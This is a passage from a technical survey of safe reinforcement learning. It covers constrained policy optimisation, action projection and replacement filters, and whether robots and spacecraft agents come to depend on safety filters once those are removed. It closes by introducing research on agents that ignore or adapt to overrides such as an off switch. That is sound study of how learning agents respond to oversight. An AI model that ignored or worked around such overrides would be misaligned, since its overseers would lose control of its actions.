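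*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao and Borrelli, 2025) uses a similar allowance in a method called SCPO, which does not need to know the slope. SCPO starts from a certified backup controller and adds a neural network that initially outputs zero, so the first policy is the backup. During training, SCPO replaces each proposed change to the network's weights with the nearest combination of recent changes that the curvature bound shows to be safe. It can always leave the weights unchanged, so it needs no recovery phase.

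The proof that every policy stays safe is also by induction. It requires a safe first policy, a solution to the projection at every update, and a correct bound on curvature. In practice, SCPO does not have a correct curvature bound. It sets the bound from the steepest change seen so far and raises it after the data show it is too low.

The procedure differs from the proof in two more ways. First, Cao and Borrelli define safety for control tasks over a whole region of states, but SCPO checks only a grid of points. Their control test used a 50 by 50 grid covering positions and speeds from −15 to 15, so neighbouring points were about 0.6 apart. Second, SCPO has to measure the safety of each proposed policy before repairing it. This is harmless with a model, as in that test, but on a real machine it could mean running an unsafe policy.

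In that test, SCPO imitated a demonstrator that Cao and Borrelli had designed to be harmful. The resulting policy came closer to the demonstrator's behaviour but, unlike the demonstrator, still stabilised the system wherever the backup could. The test is small, but it checks SCPO's limit on the worst result over all the starting states on its grid, which CPO does not attempt. Under this limit, a good result from one start cannot make up for a bad result from another.

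Both methods depend on starting with a safe policy. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) addresses the case where the first policy may exceed the budget. The method first finds an improved policy without the limits of a neural network, which is guaranteed to move towards the set of policies that meet the constraints. It then trains a network to copy that policy. Mattick and colleagues prove that this kind of incremental method converges to the safe set, and they report results comparable to or better than highly tuned alternatives.

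Even if training converges to a policy that meets the budget, earlier policies can exceed it. If each update halved the excess, a policy that started 8 over the budget would still be 1 over after three updates. An imperfect copy of the updated policy could also lose some of that progress.

### Certifying a policy before each episode

In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the constraint as a minimum expected utility instead of a maximum expected cost. Before each episode, their algorithm considers policies that put more and more weight on utility, calculates a cautious lower estimate of each one's utility, and runs the first policy whose estimate reaches that minimum.

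Suppose the threshold is 0.5, three candidates have estimated utilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.66, and the allowance for uncertainty is 0.12. Subtracting the allowance gives lower estimates of 0.43, 0.48 and 0.54. Only the third is above the threshold, so the algorithm runs that policy. Early in training, the allowance might be 0.3, and then none of the three passes. The algorithm then keeps increasing the weight up to a cap. If no candidate has passed by then, it runs the last one without a certificate. It could run a known safe policy instead, but the method does not assume that one exists.

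For this reason, the theorem limits only the total shortfall over K episodes. This total is what Zhou and colleagues call hard violation, in which an episode above the threshold cannot offset one below it. If policies alternate between utilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average meets the threshold of 0.5 and the soft violation is zero, but the hard violation grows by 0.2 every second episode.

At best, the bound on total hard violation grows roughly with √K, where K is the number of episodes, so the bound on the average violation per episode halves when K quadruples. Zhou and colleagues state that this does not imply safety in each episode during learning. The bound also leaves out the random actions that the algorithm takes to collect data. When Zhou and colleagues count a policy that includes some of this exploration, the bound on the total grows with K^(7/8), and halving the bound on the average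 takes 256 times as many episodes.

The assumptions are strong. The transition probabilities must have a simple underlying structure, the true model must be on a finite list of candidates, and the algorithm must fit models and plan exactly. Some policy must also exceed the threshold by a margin. Even then, a certificate covers only the policy's expected utility, so a certified policy can still fall below the threshold in a single episode.

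### When an average is enough

An average budget is acceptable only if savings in one episode can offset an overrun in another. A warehouse that pays its electricity bill monthly can offset an expensive day with several cheap ones. But a drone cannot use the charge it saved on yesterday's flight, and low radiation doses given to other patients do not help one who receives too much.

An average budget limits how often episodes can have high costs. If costs are never negative and average at most d, no more than one episode in k can cost kd or more. To ensure that at least 90 per cent of episodes cost less than 1, a designer could set the average budget at 0.1. This is usually far stricter than necessary, and it doesn't cap the cost of any single episode in the remaining 10 per cent.

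A compromise is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 1 per cent. This average is called the conditional value at risk. Sootla and colleagues tried using it to approximate a budget for every episode. The method failed on a task where a robot arm had to reach a target. It did fairly well on navigation tasks, but a significant number of episodes still went over the budget.

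## How correcting actions changes what the agent learns

A repair step affects learning as well as safety, because the agent may propose one action and see the result of another. Suppose a motor accepts commands between −5 and 5, but only those between −1 and 1 are safe in the present state. An untrained policy that samples commands uniformly from the full range proposes an unsafe one 80 per cent of the time. With projection, 40 per cent of executed actions are exactly −1 and another 40 per cent are exactly 1, so most of the agent's experience comes from the edges of the safe range. With a fixed fallback of 0, 80 per cent of executed actions are 0. Random replacement and masking both spread executed actions evenly between −1 and 1.

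### Five algorithms on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues measured how much these differences matter by training agents to balance an inverted pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor, restricted to a vertical plane, at a fixed point. PPO, TD3 and SAC chose from a continuous range of actions, while DQN and a second version of PPO chose from a discrete list. Each combination of algorithm and repair ran with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

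All the repairs used the same check, based on an invariant safe set that allows for disturbances within a known bound. The simulator drew its disturbances from that same range, so the model behind the check was guaranteed to cover the simulated system.

No agent with a repair step violated a constraint during or after training, as expected from the induction argument. Agents without a repair step violated constraints during training. When these agents were tested on the quadrotor for 30 episodes after training, SAC, TD3 and continuous PPO still had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent, but discrete PPO had learned to avoid violations.

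The table shows average test results on the quadrotor for three of the algorithms. A reward closer to zero is better. (The paper's reward formula gives only positive values, so the published figures are probably shifted.) An intervention is a step on which the repair changed the action.

| Algorithm | Reward, no repair | Reward, random replacement | Reward, projection | Reward, masking | Interventions, replacement | Interventions, projection |
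|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 | 23% | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 | 2% | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 12% | 26% |

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average, ahead of projection and masking, although projection was best for continuous PPO and masking for TD3. Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement scored −0.18 and intervened on 8 per cent of steps, while projection scored −0.24 and intervened on 37 per cent. SAC scored −0.15 with replacement and −0.20 with projection, and DQN scored −0.05 with replacement and −0.09 with projection. Masking's intervention rates are not comparable because the paper measures the size of the safe range instead of counting changed actions.

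Masking has a particular disadvantage with continuous actions because the benchmark's version needs a box-shaped safe range with the same centre as the full range. If the motor's safe commands ran from −1 to 4, the largest such box would be −1 to 1, and masking would rule out 60 per cent of the safe range. Masking performed well on the pendulum, which has one action component, but had mixed results on the quadrotor, which has two.

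Projection moved actions to the edge of the safe range. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left few safe actions at the next step, and that several unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost none. The braking car had the same problem when projection let it coast until it had no distance to spare. Small numerical errors also made some projection problems unsolvable, so the method needed a fallback.

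### Four ways to record a corrected step

A learning algorithm stores each step as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. After a correction, the designer must choose which action to store. Suppose the policy proposes action 3, the repair step replaces it with 1, and the reward is 0.5. Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to record such a step, shown here with a penalty of 0.2 and the average reward each produced on the quadrotor.

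| Record | What the algorithm stores | PPO, replacement | PPO, projection | TD3, replacement | TD3, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 3 earned 0.5 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 3 earned 0.3 | −0.11 | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| Executed action | 1 earned 0.5 | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Both | 3 earned 0.3, and 1 earned 0.5 | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

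PPO here refers to the discrete version. On average across all five algorithms, training on the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. The researchers used a simple constant penalty.

Learning from executed actions works badly for PPO, even though those actions produced the rewards, because PPO is an on-policy algorithm, meaning that it assumes its current policy chose the actions in its data. For example, a policy might draw proposals from a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 1. If the safe range ends at 1, projection turns nearly all of them into 1. PPO compares each reward with a prediction and makes the recorded action less likely if the reward was lower. If the prediction is always slightly too high, the errors cancel out when PPO records proposals, because half of them lie above 3 and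 half below. When it records executed actions, every error makes 1 less likely and pushes the centre of the curve farther from the safe range. This may be why PPO agents that learned from executed actions needed corrections on 68 to 86 per cent of steps.

TD3, SAC and DQN are off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that some other policy chose. For them, "1 earned 0.5" is a valid observation wherever the 1 came from. Krasowski and colleagues report that recording the executed action helps projection and harms replacement, but their test results suggest that the choice of algorithm matters more than the choice between those two methods. With projection, recording the executed action instead of the proposed one slightly improved all three off-policy algorithms and worsened both versions of PPO. They advise using the penalty where possible and recording executed actions only with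 off-policy algorithms.

With masking over a discrete list, the proposed and executed actions are the same, so the question does not arise. But DQN updates an action's value using the best value available in the next state, and this maximum must include only safe actions. Otherwise, an unsafe action that the agent can never try may keep an inflated initial value and make every action that leads to that state look better than it is.

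### Why proposals of 3 and 5 look the same

Suppose the motor's reward for executing action a is −(a − 0.2)², so the best action is 0.2. Projection turns proposals of 3 and 5 into 1, and both earn −0.64. Because of this effect, called action aliasing, the agent can't tell from the reward that 3 is closer to the safe range than 5, or that it should propose something smaller.

A small change to a proposed action between −1 and 1 changes the executed action by the same amount, so the correction has a slope of 1. For proposals above 1, the executed action stays at 1, so the slope is zero. Many algorithms improve a policy by following slopes, so a proposal of 3 gives them no direction for improvement.

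When an action has several components, projection may remove only part of the information the agent learns from. If the only limit is that the first component may not exceed 1, projection changes a proposal of (3, 0.5) to (1, 0.5). Changing the proposal's first component slightly has no effect, but changing the second still does. The agent can therefore learn to move along the boundary but not back towards it. At the corner of a square safe set, where (3, 5) becomes (1, 1), the slopes in both directions are zero.

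Replacement also hides differences between unsafe proposals. Krasowski and colleagues write the chance of reaching state s′ from s after an unsafe proposal as

T_r(s, s′) = Σ π_r(ã | s) T(s, ã, s′),

where π_r is the rule that picks the replacement ã, T is the ordinary transition probability, and the sum runs over the safe actions. The proposal does not appear in the formula, so every unsafe proposal in a given state has the same prospects.

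One likely reason projection needed so many more interventions is that it can reward unsafe proposals. Suppose the reward equals the executed action, the largest safe action is 1, and the policy adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the policy aims at 1, half of its proposals fall below 1, and the average reward is 0.80. If it aims at 3, projection turns almost every proposal into exactly 1, and the average reward is close to 1. With random replacement, aiming at 3 gives an average reward of about 0, and the best target is about 0.75, which is safe. This would explain why SAC needed corrections on 52 per cent of steps with projection and only 5 per cent with replacement, though the benchmark did not test the explanation.

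### Correction in the environment or in the policy

A designer can treat projection as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. In the first case, the agent learns the consequences of its proposed actions without knowing that anything changes them. In the second, the agent learns about the executed actions, and the training algorithm calculates how each one depends on the proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare the two approaches mathematically and in experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They assume that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, so each proposal has only one nearest safe action.

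The best achievable return is provably the same in both cases. Training is also identical for some algorithms that use a stochastic policy and a critic that rates states but not actions. The critic receives the same states and rewards under either approach, and the policy update depends on the policy's probability of proposing the action, so computing it doesn't require the gradient of the correction.

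The approaches differ for deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in the same state. If the correction is part of the policy, the training algorithm multiplies three slopes:

(value per unit of executed action) × (executed action per unit of proposal) × (proposal per unit of policy parameter).

In the motor example with a best action of 0.2, the first slope is −1.6 at the executed action of 1, which indicates that a smaller action would be better. But the second slope is zero, so the product is zero and the policy keeps proposing 3.

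If the correction is part of the environment, the critic rates proposals directly. A perfect critic would give every proposal above 1 the same value, so its slope there would also be zero. A real critic is a neural network fitted to a limited number of examples, so its slope at 3 may not be exactly zero. That error can lead the policy back towards the safe range or further away from it. Putting the correction in the policy causes more harm because the slope above 1 is then always zero, however inaccurate the critic is.

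Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect of correcting actions using a single state of a quadrotor. They trained a critic and then updated a deterministic policy 50 times. Without a correction, the policy reached the best action, which happened to be safe. When the correction was part of the environment, the policy settled on an unsafe action whose projection was not the best safe action. When the correction was part of the policy, the policy also failed to reach the best action, because it could not improve in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set.

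The full experiments cover deterministic and random policies on tasks where the set of safe actions depends on the state. Consistent with the theory, action aliasing did more damage when the correction was part of the policy, but with a suitable remedy, this approach matched or outperformed the improved environment approach across a range of tasks. The policy approach requires more computation because the algorithm has to differentiate through the projection problem. Treating the correction as part of the environment preserves the learning algorithm and any guarantees it already has.

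### What a penalty restores

The usual remedy in the environment approach is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

penalty = w‖proposed − executed‖².

With w = 0.1, the penalty is 0.4 for a proposal of 3 and 1.6 for a proposal of 5. In the motor example, this lowers their total rewards from −0.64 each to −1.04 and −2.24. The slope of the reward at 3 is no longer zero, and following it moves the proposal back towards the safe range.

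A constant penalty of 0.2 would give proposals of 3 and 5 the same total, −0.84, which is worse than the total for a proposal of 1. An agent can learn from that difference if its proposals vary enough for some to land inside the safe range, which is consistent with the constant penalty's good results in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including tests on a real quadrotor, in which penalties proportional to the correction often did better than constant penalties or none.

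In principle, a penalty need not reduce the agent's reward, because a deterministic policy can propose the best safe action itself and never be penalized. A noisy policy is penalized whenever it overshoots by accident, so it may stay farther from the limit than the task requires. A penalty that is too high can also teach an agent early in training to avoid places where it often needs correction, such as a narrow doorway on the way to its goal. Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning than theirs, and that an agent may find ways to exploit the modified reward.

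A penalty in the reward cannot restore the learning signal when the correction is part of the policy, because the signal is still multiplied by the correction's slope, which is zero. Researchers have instead added the distance between the proposed and executed actions directly to the policy's training loss. When Markgraf and colleagues demonstrated this on a navigation task, the added term moved the proposed action back to the boundary of the safe set but no farther.

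They propose training a second critic to estimate the total of present and future penalties after each proposed action. The critic's gradient reaches the policy without passing through the correction. Unlike the distance term, the critic also counts later corrections, so it can discourage an action that is safe now but leads to a state where the agent will need many corrections. In the demonstration, it had much the same effect as a reward penalty in the environment approach.

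### Training with a perfect filter

A repaired agent that learns well might still perform worse than the best safe agent. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not happen if the filter is perfect. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. An action is safe here if it cannot take the system out of the largest invariant safe set.

The theorem has three parts. An agent that trains with the filter never leaves the safe set. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges in the filtered environment. If the trained policy's return is within ε of the best possible in that environment, the return of the policy and filter together is within ε of the best any safe policy could achieve.

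The last part follows from the equation for the best value of a state:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

The equation for an ideal safe agent takes the maximum over all safe actions, while the filtered agent's equation takes it over all proposals, each evaluated after filtering. In the motor example, the ideal agent can choose any action from −1 to 1. The filtered agent can propose anything from −5 to 5, and filtering turns these proposals into every action from −1 to 1. The two equations therefore have the same maximum. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, each has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal.

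This argument holds whichever action the filter substitutes for an unsafe proposal. Projection and a fixed fallback lead to the same best value, as long as every safe action remains available.

Several assumptions limit what the theorem covers in practice:

- Every training episode starts in the largest invariant safe set.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. This excludes a filter that keeps learning alongside the agent. It also excludes one that stores its last verified plan, unless the state includes that plan.
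- The algorithm's own conditions for convergence, such as enough exploration, also hold with the filter in place. Oh and colleagues give Q-learning with a separate stored value for each state and action as an example. Deep reinforcement learning generally has no such proof.
- A perfect filter exists, and it stays in place after training.

The hardest condition to meet is that the filter be perfect. Oh and colleagues note that computing it exactly does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, and the observations in their tasks have 40 and 72 dimensions.

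They describe the result as applying to "sufficiently permissive" filters, but the theorem assumes a perfect filter and doesn't bound the loss for any other. If a filter keeps the system in a smaller invariant set and allows every action that stays there, the same argument shows that training can find the best policy within that set. More training cannot remove the difference between that policy and the best safe one. For example, if a car's filter assumes weaker brakes than the car has, the car must drive more slowly than necessary, however long the agent trains.

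The theorem also compares the filtered agent only with other safe agents. If breaking the rules pays, an unfiltered agent can still earn more.

### Reward in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues also measured reward in their two simulated car tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. In Goal, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. They trained SAC agents with each of their two filters, one that simulates the fallback and one that uses a learned safety estimate. For comparison, they trained CPO and an unfiltered SAC agent whose episodes ended at the first violation. Each method had 100,000 training steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

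On Goal, the two filtered agents achieved almost the same return, at least matching unfiltered SAC. CPO achieved much less within the budget but caught up when trained to convergence. On Circle, the agent with the simulating filter learned much faster than all the others and finished with a clearly higher return. CPO remained below it even after converging.

The theorem predicts no loss of performance, but not faster learning. Oh and colleagues suggest that the shape of the Circle task explains the gain. High speed near the circle often leads to the wall, so the filter removes many wasted attempts and leaves the agent with more useful experience. On Goal, the shortest route often avoids the obstacles, so the filter has less to remove. Krasowski and colleagues likewise found that agents with repaired actions learned about as fast as unprotected ones or faster, and started with higher rewards.

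These experiments support the claim that filtering need not reduce reward, but they do not test the theorem's exact conditions. Both filters use learned approximations, and the simulating filter rejects an action if its one fallback fails the test, even if another response would be safe. The violation counts also exclude any violations during the fallback policy's training, which took two million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the training of the agents it protected.

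### How the theorem fits the benchmark

The choice of repair made a big difference in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. This is consistent with the theorem that a good filter does not reduce long-run performance, because the theorem's conditions did not hold there. Training was finite, and the safe set was probably smaller than the largest possible one.

SAC scored −0.15 with replacement and −0.20 with projection, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each case. Both methods used the same cautious safe set and left safe actions unchanged, so the best achievable reward was the same for both. The gap must therefore come from how the agents learned, not from the safe set.

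Action aliasing can cause such a gap without contradicting the theorem. In the motor example, the best value with projection is zero, because the agent can propose 0.2, but an algorithm that follows slopes may still get stuck at a proposal of 3 and earn −0.64. The theorem applies only to algorithms that get close to the optimum, and it doesn't guarantee that a particular algorithm will do so in 200,000 steps.

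Oh and colleagues also used a combination with relatively little aliasing. They trained with SAC, which has a random policy, and replaced unsafe proposals with a fallback policy's actions. In the benchmark, SAC with a fixed fallback controller needed corrections on 17 per cent of steps, compared with 52 per cent for projection. The good results of Oh and colleagues therefore provide little evidence about projection, especially with a deterministic policy.

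A cautious safe set can lower the best reward that any repaired agent could reach, but the benchmark provides only weak evidence of how much. The unprotected discrete PPO agent had no violations in testing and scored −0.11. The same algorithm also scored −0.11 with random replacement and a penalty, so the safe set does not seem to have lowered its reward much.

The fix for an agent that performs poorly with a filter therefore depends on the cause. A larger safe set raises the best reward available, while a penalty or a different replacement rule helps the agent reach it. Neither the theorem nor a high return shows that the agent has learned to propose safe actions. For example, if the best safe action is 1, a policy that always proposes 3 is optimal as long as projection stays in place, because projection replaces 3 with 1.

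## What happens when the fallback is removed after training

If an engineer removes the projection from a policy that always proposes 3, the motor receives 3 instead of 1. An agent is dependent on a repair step if it needs that step to behave safely or to succeed after training. Engineers may remove a repair step before deployment because the machine lacks the computing power to run it or because its sensors are too noisy for the check. Whether removal is safe depends on what the agent learned while the repair step was correcting it.

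### Docking a spacecraft with and without the filter

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, partly to find out whether agents become dependent on a filter. They used 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, filter and training setup, with ten random seeds for each, and tested the trained agents with and without a filter.

The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft starts at rest between 100 and 150 m from its target and must come within 20 m of it at a speed below 0.2 m/s. If it enters this zone any faster, it crashes. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls with the distance d:

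v ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205d.

The speed limit is 0.46 m/s at 125 m and 0.24 m/s at 20 m. An agent can therefore obey the limit throughout its approach and still crash, so even a perfect filter does not guarantee success.

Docking agents were trained with a Simplex filter or a barrier filter, each in an explicit or an implicit version. The table shows results for PPO in two dimensions with the implicit Simplex filter, which simulates its backup controller.

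| Training setup | Docked with filter | Docked without filter | Violations per episode without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Filter, learning from executed actions | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Removing the filter cut success from 92 to 34 per cent for agents trained with it but without a penalty, and from 73 to 46 per cent for those that were penalised for each intervention. In three dimensions, removing the filter did not reduce the penalised agents' success, which was 89 per cent with it and 92 per cent without.

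On the pendulum, most PPO agents balanced well enough that the filter never intervened in testing, so removing it made no difference. PPO agents trained on executed actions, however, completed every 200-step episode with the filter but lasted an average of 65 steps without it.

### Dependence or an unknown speed limit

The drop from 92 to 34 per cent does not prove that training with a filter made the agents dependent on it, because agents that had trained without a filter or a penalty showed a similar drop, from 73 to 27 per cent. Without the filter, the filter-trained agents docked slightly more often than the others, so training with it had not made them worse on their own.

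Both groups had trained on a reward for getting closer and docking, with a penalty for crashing but none for breaking the speed limit. The filter had enforced the limit, but the agents had not learned it from the filter. Agents that trained without a filter but were penalized for each violation did learn the limit. On their own, they docked 93 per cent of the time, with about one violation per episode.

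An unpenalised agent can rely on a filter to limit its speed. With the explicit barrier filter, such agents took an average of 327 steps per episode, and the filter intervened on 288 of them. After the filter was removed, their episodes lasted 137 steps, of which 127 broke the limit, and success fell from 96 to 23 per cent. PPO's discount factor was about 0.989, so a reward 327 steps away counted for 2 per cent of its full value. Agents therefore had good reason to go as fast as the filter allowed.

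Success rates can also hide an agent's dependence on the filter. Unpenalised agents trained with the explicit Simplex filter, which uses a formula for the safe set, docked in 85 per cent of episodes with the filter and 83 per cent without it. But without it they violated the speed limit 155 times in an average episode of 230 steps.

### Why a penalty sometimes failed

The next table shows PPO agents that paid a penalty during training with each of the four filters.

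| Filter | 2D success, with / without filter | 2D violations without filter | 3D success, with / without filter | 3D violations without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Simplex | 88% / 89% | 1 | 94% / 93% | 1 |
| Implicit Simplex | 73% / 46% | 148 | 89% / 92% | 1 |
| Explicit barrier | 93% / 80% | 153 | 89% / 89% | 6 |
| Implicit barrier | 95% / 77% | 156 | 3% / 0% | 78 |

A likely reason for the mixed results is that the penalty was small. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, while approaching from 125 m to 20 m added 1.3 and docking added another 1. With the implicit Simplex filter in two dimensions, penalised agents still needed 108 interventions per episode, which reduced their reward by only 0.11 in total. The penalty for exceeding the speed limit was at least 0.1 per step, which is at least 100 times the penalty for an intervention.

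The published scores suggest that some filters let agents incur the larger penalty, which they should have prevented entirely. In three dimensions with the implicit Simplex filter, unpenalised agents scored an average of −33 in tests with the filter on. Crashing, flying away from the target and needing interventions could account for only about −3 of that. The rest must have come from the speed penalty, so this filter was letting the spacecraft exceed the limit. In two dimensions, the corresponding score was 2.0, which is too high for the agents to have incurred many speed penalties.

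If the speed penalty also applied during penalised training, agents in three dimensions had a much stronger reason to slow down, which would explain why the same filter produced dependence in two dimensions but not in three. Hamilton and colleagues leave the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

### What the seeds show

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that whether an agent comes to depend on the filter is a matter of chance, varying with the random seed. They cite the large standard deviations, such as 0.34 ± 0.47 for unpenalised agents without the filter. These don't show that agents differ between seeds, because any set of successes and failures with an average of 0.34 has a standard deviation of 0.47. The figure would be the same whether ten agents each docked about a third of the time or three or four always docked and the rest never did.

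The scores are more informative. Without the filter, the penalised agents in two dimensions scored −18.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Agents that obeyed the limit scored about 2. If one of the ten agents had consistently obeyed it, the standard deviation would have been at least 6.7, so all ten seem to have depended on the filter to some extent. For the unpenalised agents, the standard deviation was 15.4, which is large enough to allow for real differences between seeds.

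Chance still matters, because an engineer deploys one trained agent, not the average of ten. The engineer can find out whether that agent depends on the filter only by testing it without the filter, in simulation or somewhere a violation does no harm.

If violations during training are acceptable, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a filter and penalising violations, which was consistently among the best setups. If training must be safe, they recommend a filter with a penalty for each intervention, preferably an explicit Simplex filter. They suggest that Simplex filters helped because these filters intervene only at the last moment, leaving the agent freer to explore.

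### Adding a safety reward in CBF-RL

The docking study combined filters with a weak penalty. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, combine a barrier filter with a much stronger one, so that a robot can eventually operate without the filter. During training, they add this term to the reward:

min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

Here h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, v is the proposed velocity, and v_safe is the velocity after filtering. The first part is negative when v violates the barrier condition, and the second is negative whenever the filter changes v.

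Suppose a robot is 1 m from an obstacle and proposes to drive straight at it at 2 m/s. With α = 1 per second, the filter slows it to 1 m/s. The first part is then −1 and, with σ = 0.5, the second is −0.98. The second part can't fall below −1, so it is almost the same for a large correction as for a very large one. The first part keeps falling as the proposal gets worse, so the agent can still learn which of two bad proposals is closer to being safe.

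In their navigation task, Yang and colleagues multiplied this term by 100, which would make it about −198 for the robot in the example. Moving towards the goal at full speed earned 20 per step. They trained four policies and tested each in 1,000 random environments, counting a run as a success if the robot reached the goal without a collision.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
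|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor safety reward | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

This is better evidence of learned dependence than the drop in the docking study, because both policies were tested without a filter. The policy trained with only the filter did 12.7 percentage points worse than the one trained without it. One plausible reason is that the filter prevented collisions during training, so the policy rarely or never received the collision penalty and got little training signal for steering around obstacles itself.

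The safety reward accounts for most of the improvement. The gap between 91.9 and 92.7 per cent is small enough to be due to chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's movement, the policy trained with both the safety reward and the filter succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time with the filter removed, compared with 87.6 per cent for the policy trained with the reward alone. That gap is harder to attribute to the choice of test environments, but the results do not show how much the policies would vary between training runs. The filter also made training safe, which the reward alone did not.

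They then trained a humanoid robot with both methods in simulation and ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when its operator's commands would have led to a collision, and climbed stairs 30 cm high, which a policy trained without the method could not. These demonstrations show that the policy can work on a real robot but not how often it fails. The paper's safety theorem covers a simplified model of the robot run by a safe controller, such as the filter, so it does not apply to the trained policy on its own.

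Even in the simple navigation task, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 per cent.

### An ablation that removes the shield from training

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, also removed a run time assurance shield, but at a different stage. Their agent chooses a control action and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save computation and communication, but a pendulum can fall over while the agent waits. If the pendulum is predicted to tilt too far at the end of the interval, the shield substitutes a backup controller's action and the shortest permitted interval.

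The ablation removed both the shield and the penalty for triggering it during training, and apparently during testing too. The average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 on a cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 on a simulated quadrotor. These results suggest that the shield, its penalty or both help an agent learn to wait longer. The ablation did not test an agent that trains with the shield and then loses it.

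Another of their results gives indirect evidence on that question. Agents trained with SAC never triggered the shield in testing on any of the three tasks, so removing it would have changed nothing in those episodes. During training, each override carried a penalty of 100, far larger than most other terms in the per-step reward.

An agent that has stopped relying on its shield may need it again if conditions change. An agent trained with DQN almost never needed the shield on the normal cart-pole, but when Haroon and colleagues reduced the system's mass by 30 per cent, the shield intervened on 14 per cent of steps. An engineer who had removed the shield after the first test would have left the agent unprotected in the second. Varying the mass during training eliminated this sensitivity to mass.

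### Repairing a policy from its interventions

If a policy already depends on the filter, the designer can use the filter's corrections as training data for it. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the designer can adjust the policy's network but no longer has its training data or reward. A safety controller checks whether the system can stay safe for a fixed number of steps after each proposed action, and substitutes another action if it can't.

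Their simpler method runs the policy and safety controller together and trains the policy to copy the executed actions. It repeats this until the safety controller does not intervene in a batch of runs. Because this is supervised learning, it doesn't need to calculate how likely the policy was to propose the executed actions, so it avoids the problem PPO has with them.

Copying a safety controller can make a policy slow or clumsy, because the controller is designed to avoid danger and not to do the task well. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the extra cost of its interventions for a policy that was optimal to begin with. If each step costs between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, the extra cost is at most

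ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2,

where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions. With 100 steps, a 10 per cent chance of at least one intervention adds 10 to the bound. A 1 per cent chance of at least three adds 49.5. The bound is loose, since the whole episode can cost only about 100, but it indicates that repeated interventions are the main concern.

Their second method tries to keep the original policy's behaviour. It takes safe runs from the repaired policy and adjusts them to be as close as possible to what the original policy would have done, without breaking the safety constraints. It then trains the policy on the adjusted runs and repeats the process.

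In one test, a car had to reach a hilltop at or below a set speed. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but always arrived too fast. The simpler repair took 89.3 steps and the second method took 84.9. In both cases, the safety controller no longer had to intervene.

They also put a patch of ice on a simulated roundabout. The original policy slid out of its lane and stayed out. Both repaired policies returned to the lane without help, but the second kept closer to the intended speed of 8 m/s, averaging 7.9 m/s compared with 7.5 m/s for the first. When the researchers removed the ice, the car repaired by the simple method cut across the inner edge of the lane, apparently because it had learned to steer inwards where it used to skid. The car repaired by the second method stayed in its lane.

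The driving test also shows why someone might want to remove a safety controller. The controller took 0.39 seconds to find a safe action, but the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. The neural network took 0.0003 seconds.

However, "safe" here means only that the safety controller never intervened in a small sample of runs, 20 for the hill and 10 for the roundabout. Even if these runs were independent, 20 without an intervention would be compatible with a true intervention rate of up to 14 per cent. The repaired driving policy also faced the same patch of ice in training and testing, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle ice elsewhere.

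### Agents that ignore overrides and agents that adapt

These remedies change the reward or the training data, but the learning algorithm also affects how an agent responds to overrides. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this with a modified-action model, which extends the Markov decision process with a rule P_A(a | s, π). The rule gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent follows policy π. The next state and reward depend on the executed action. Such a rule can represent a safety filter or a supervisor with an off switch.

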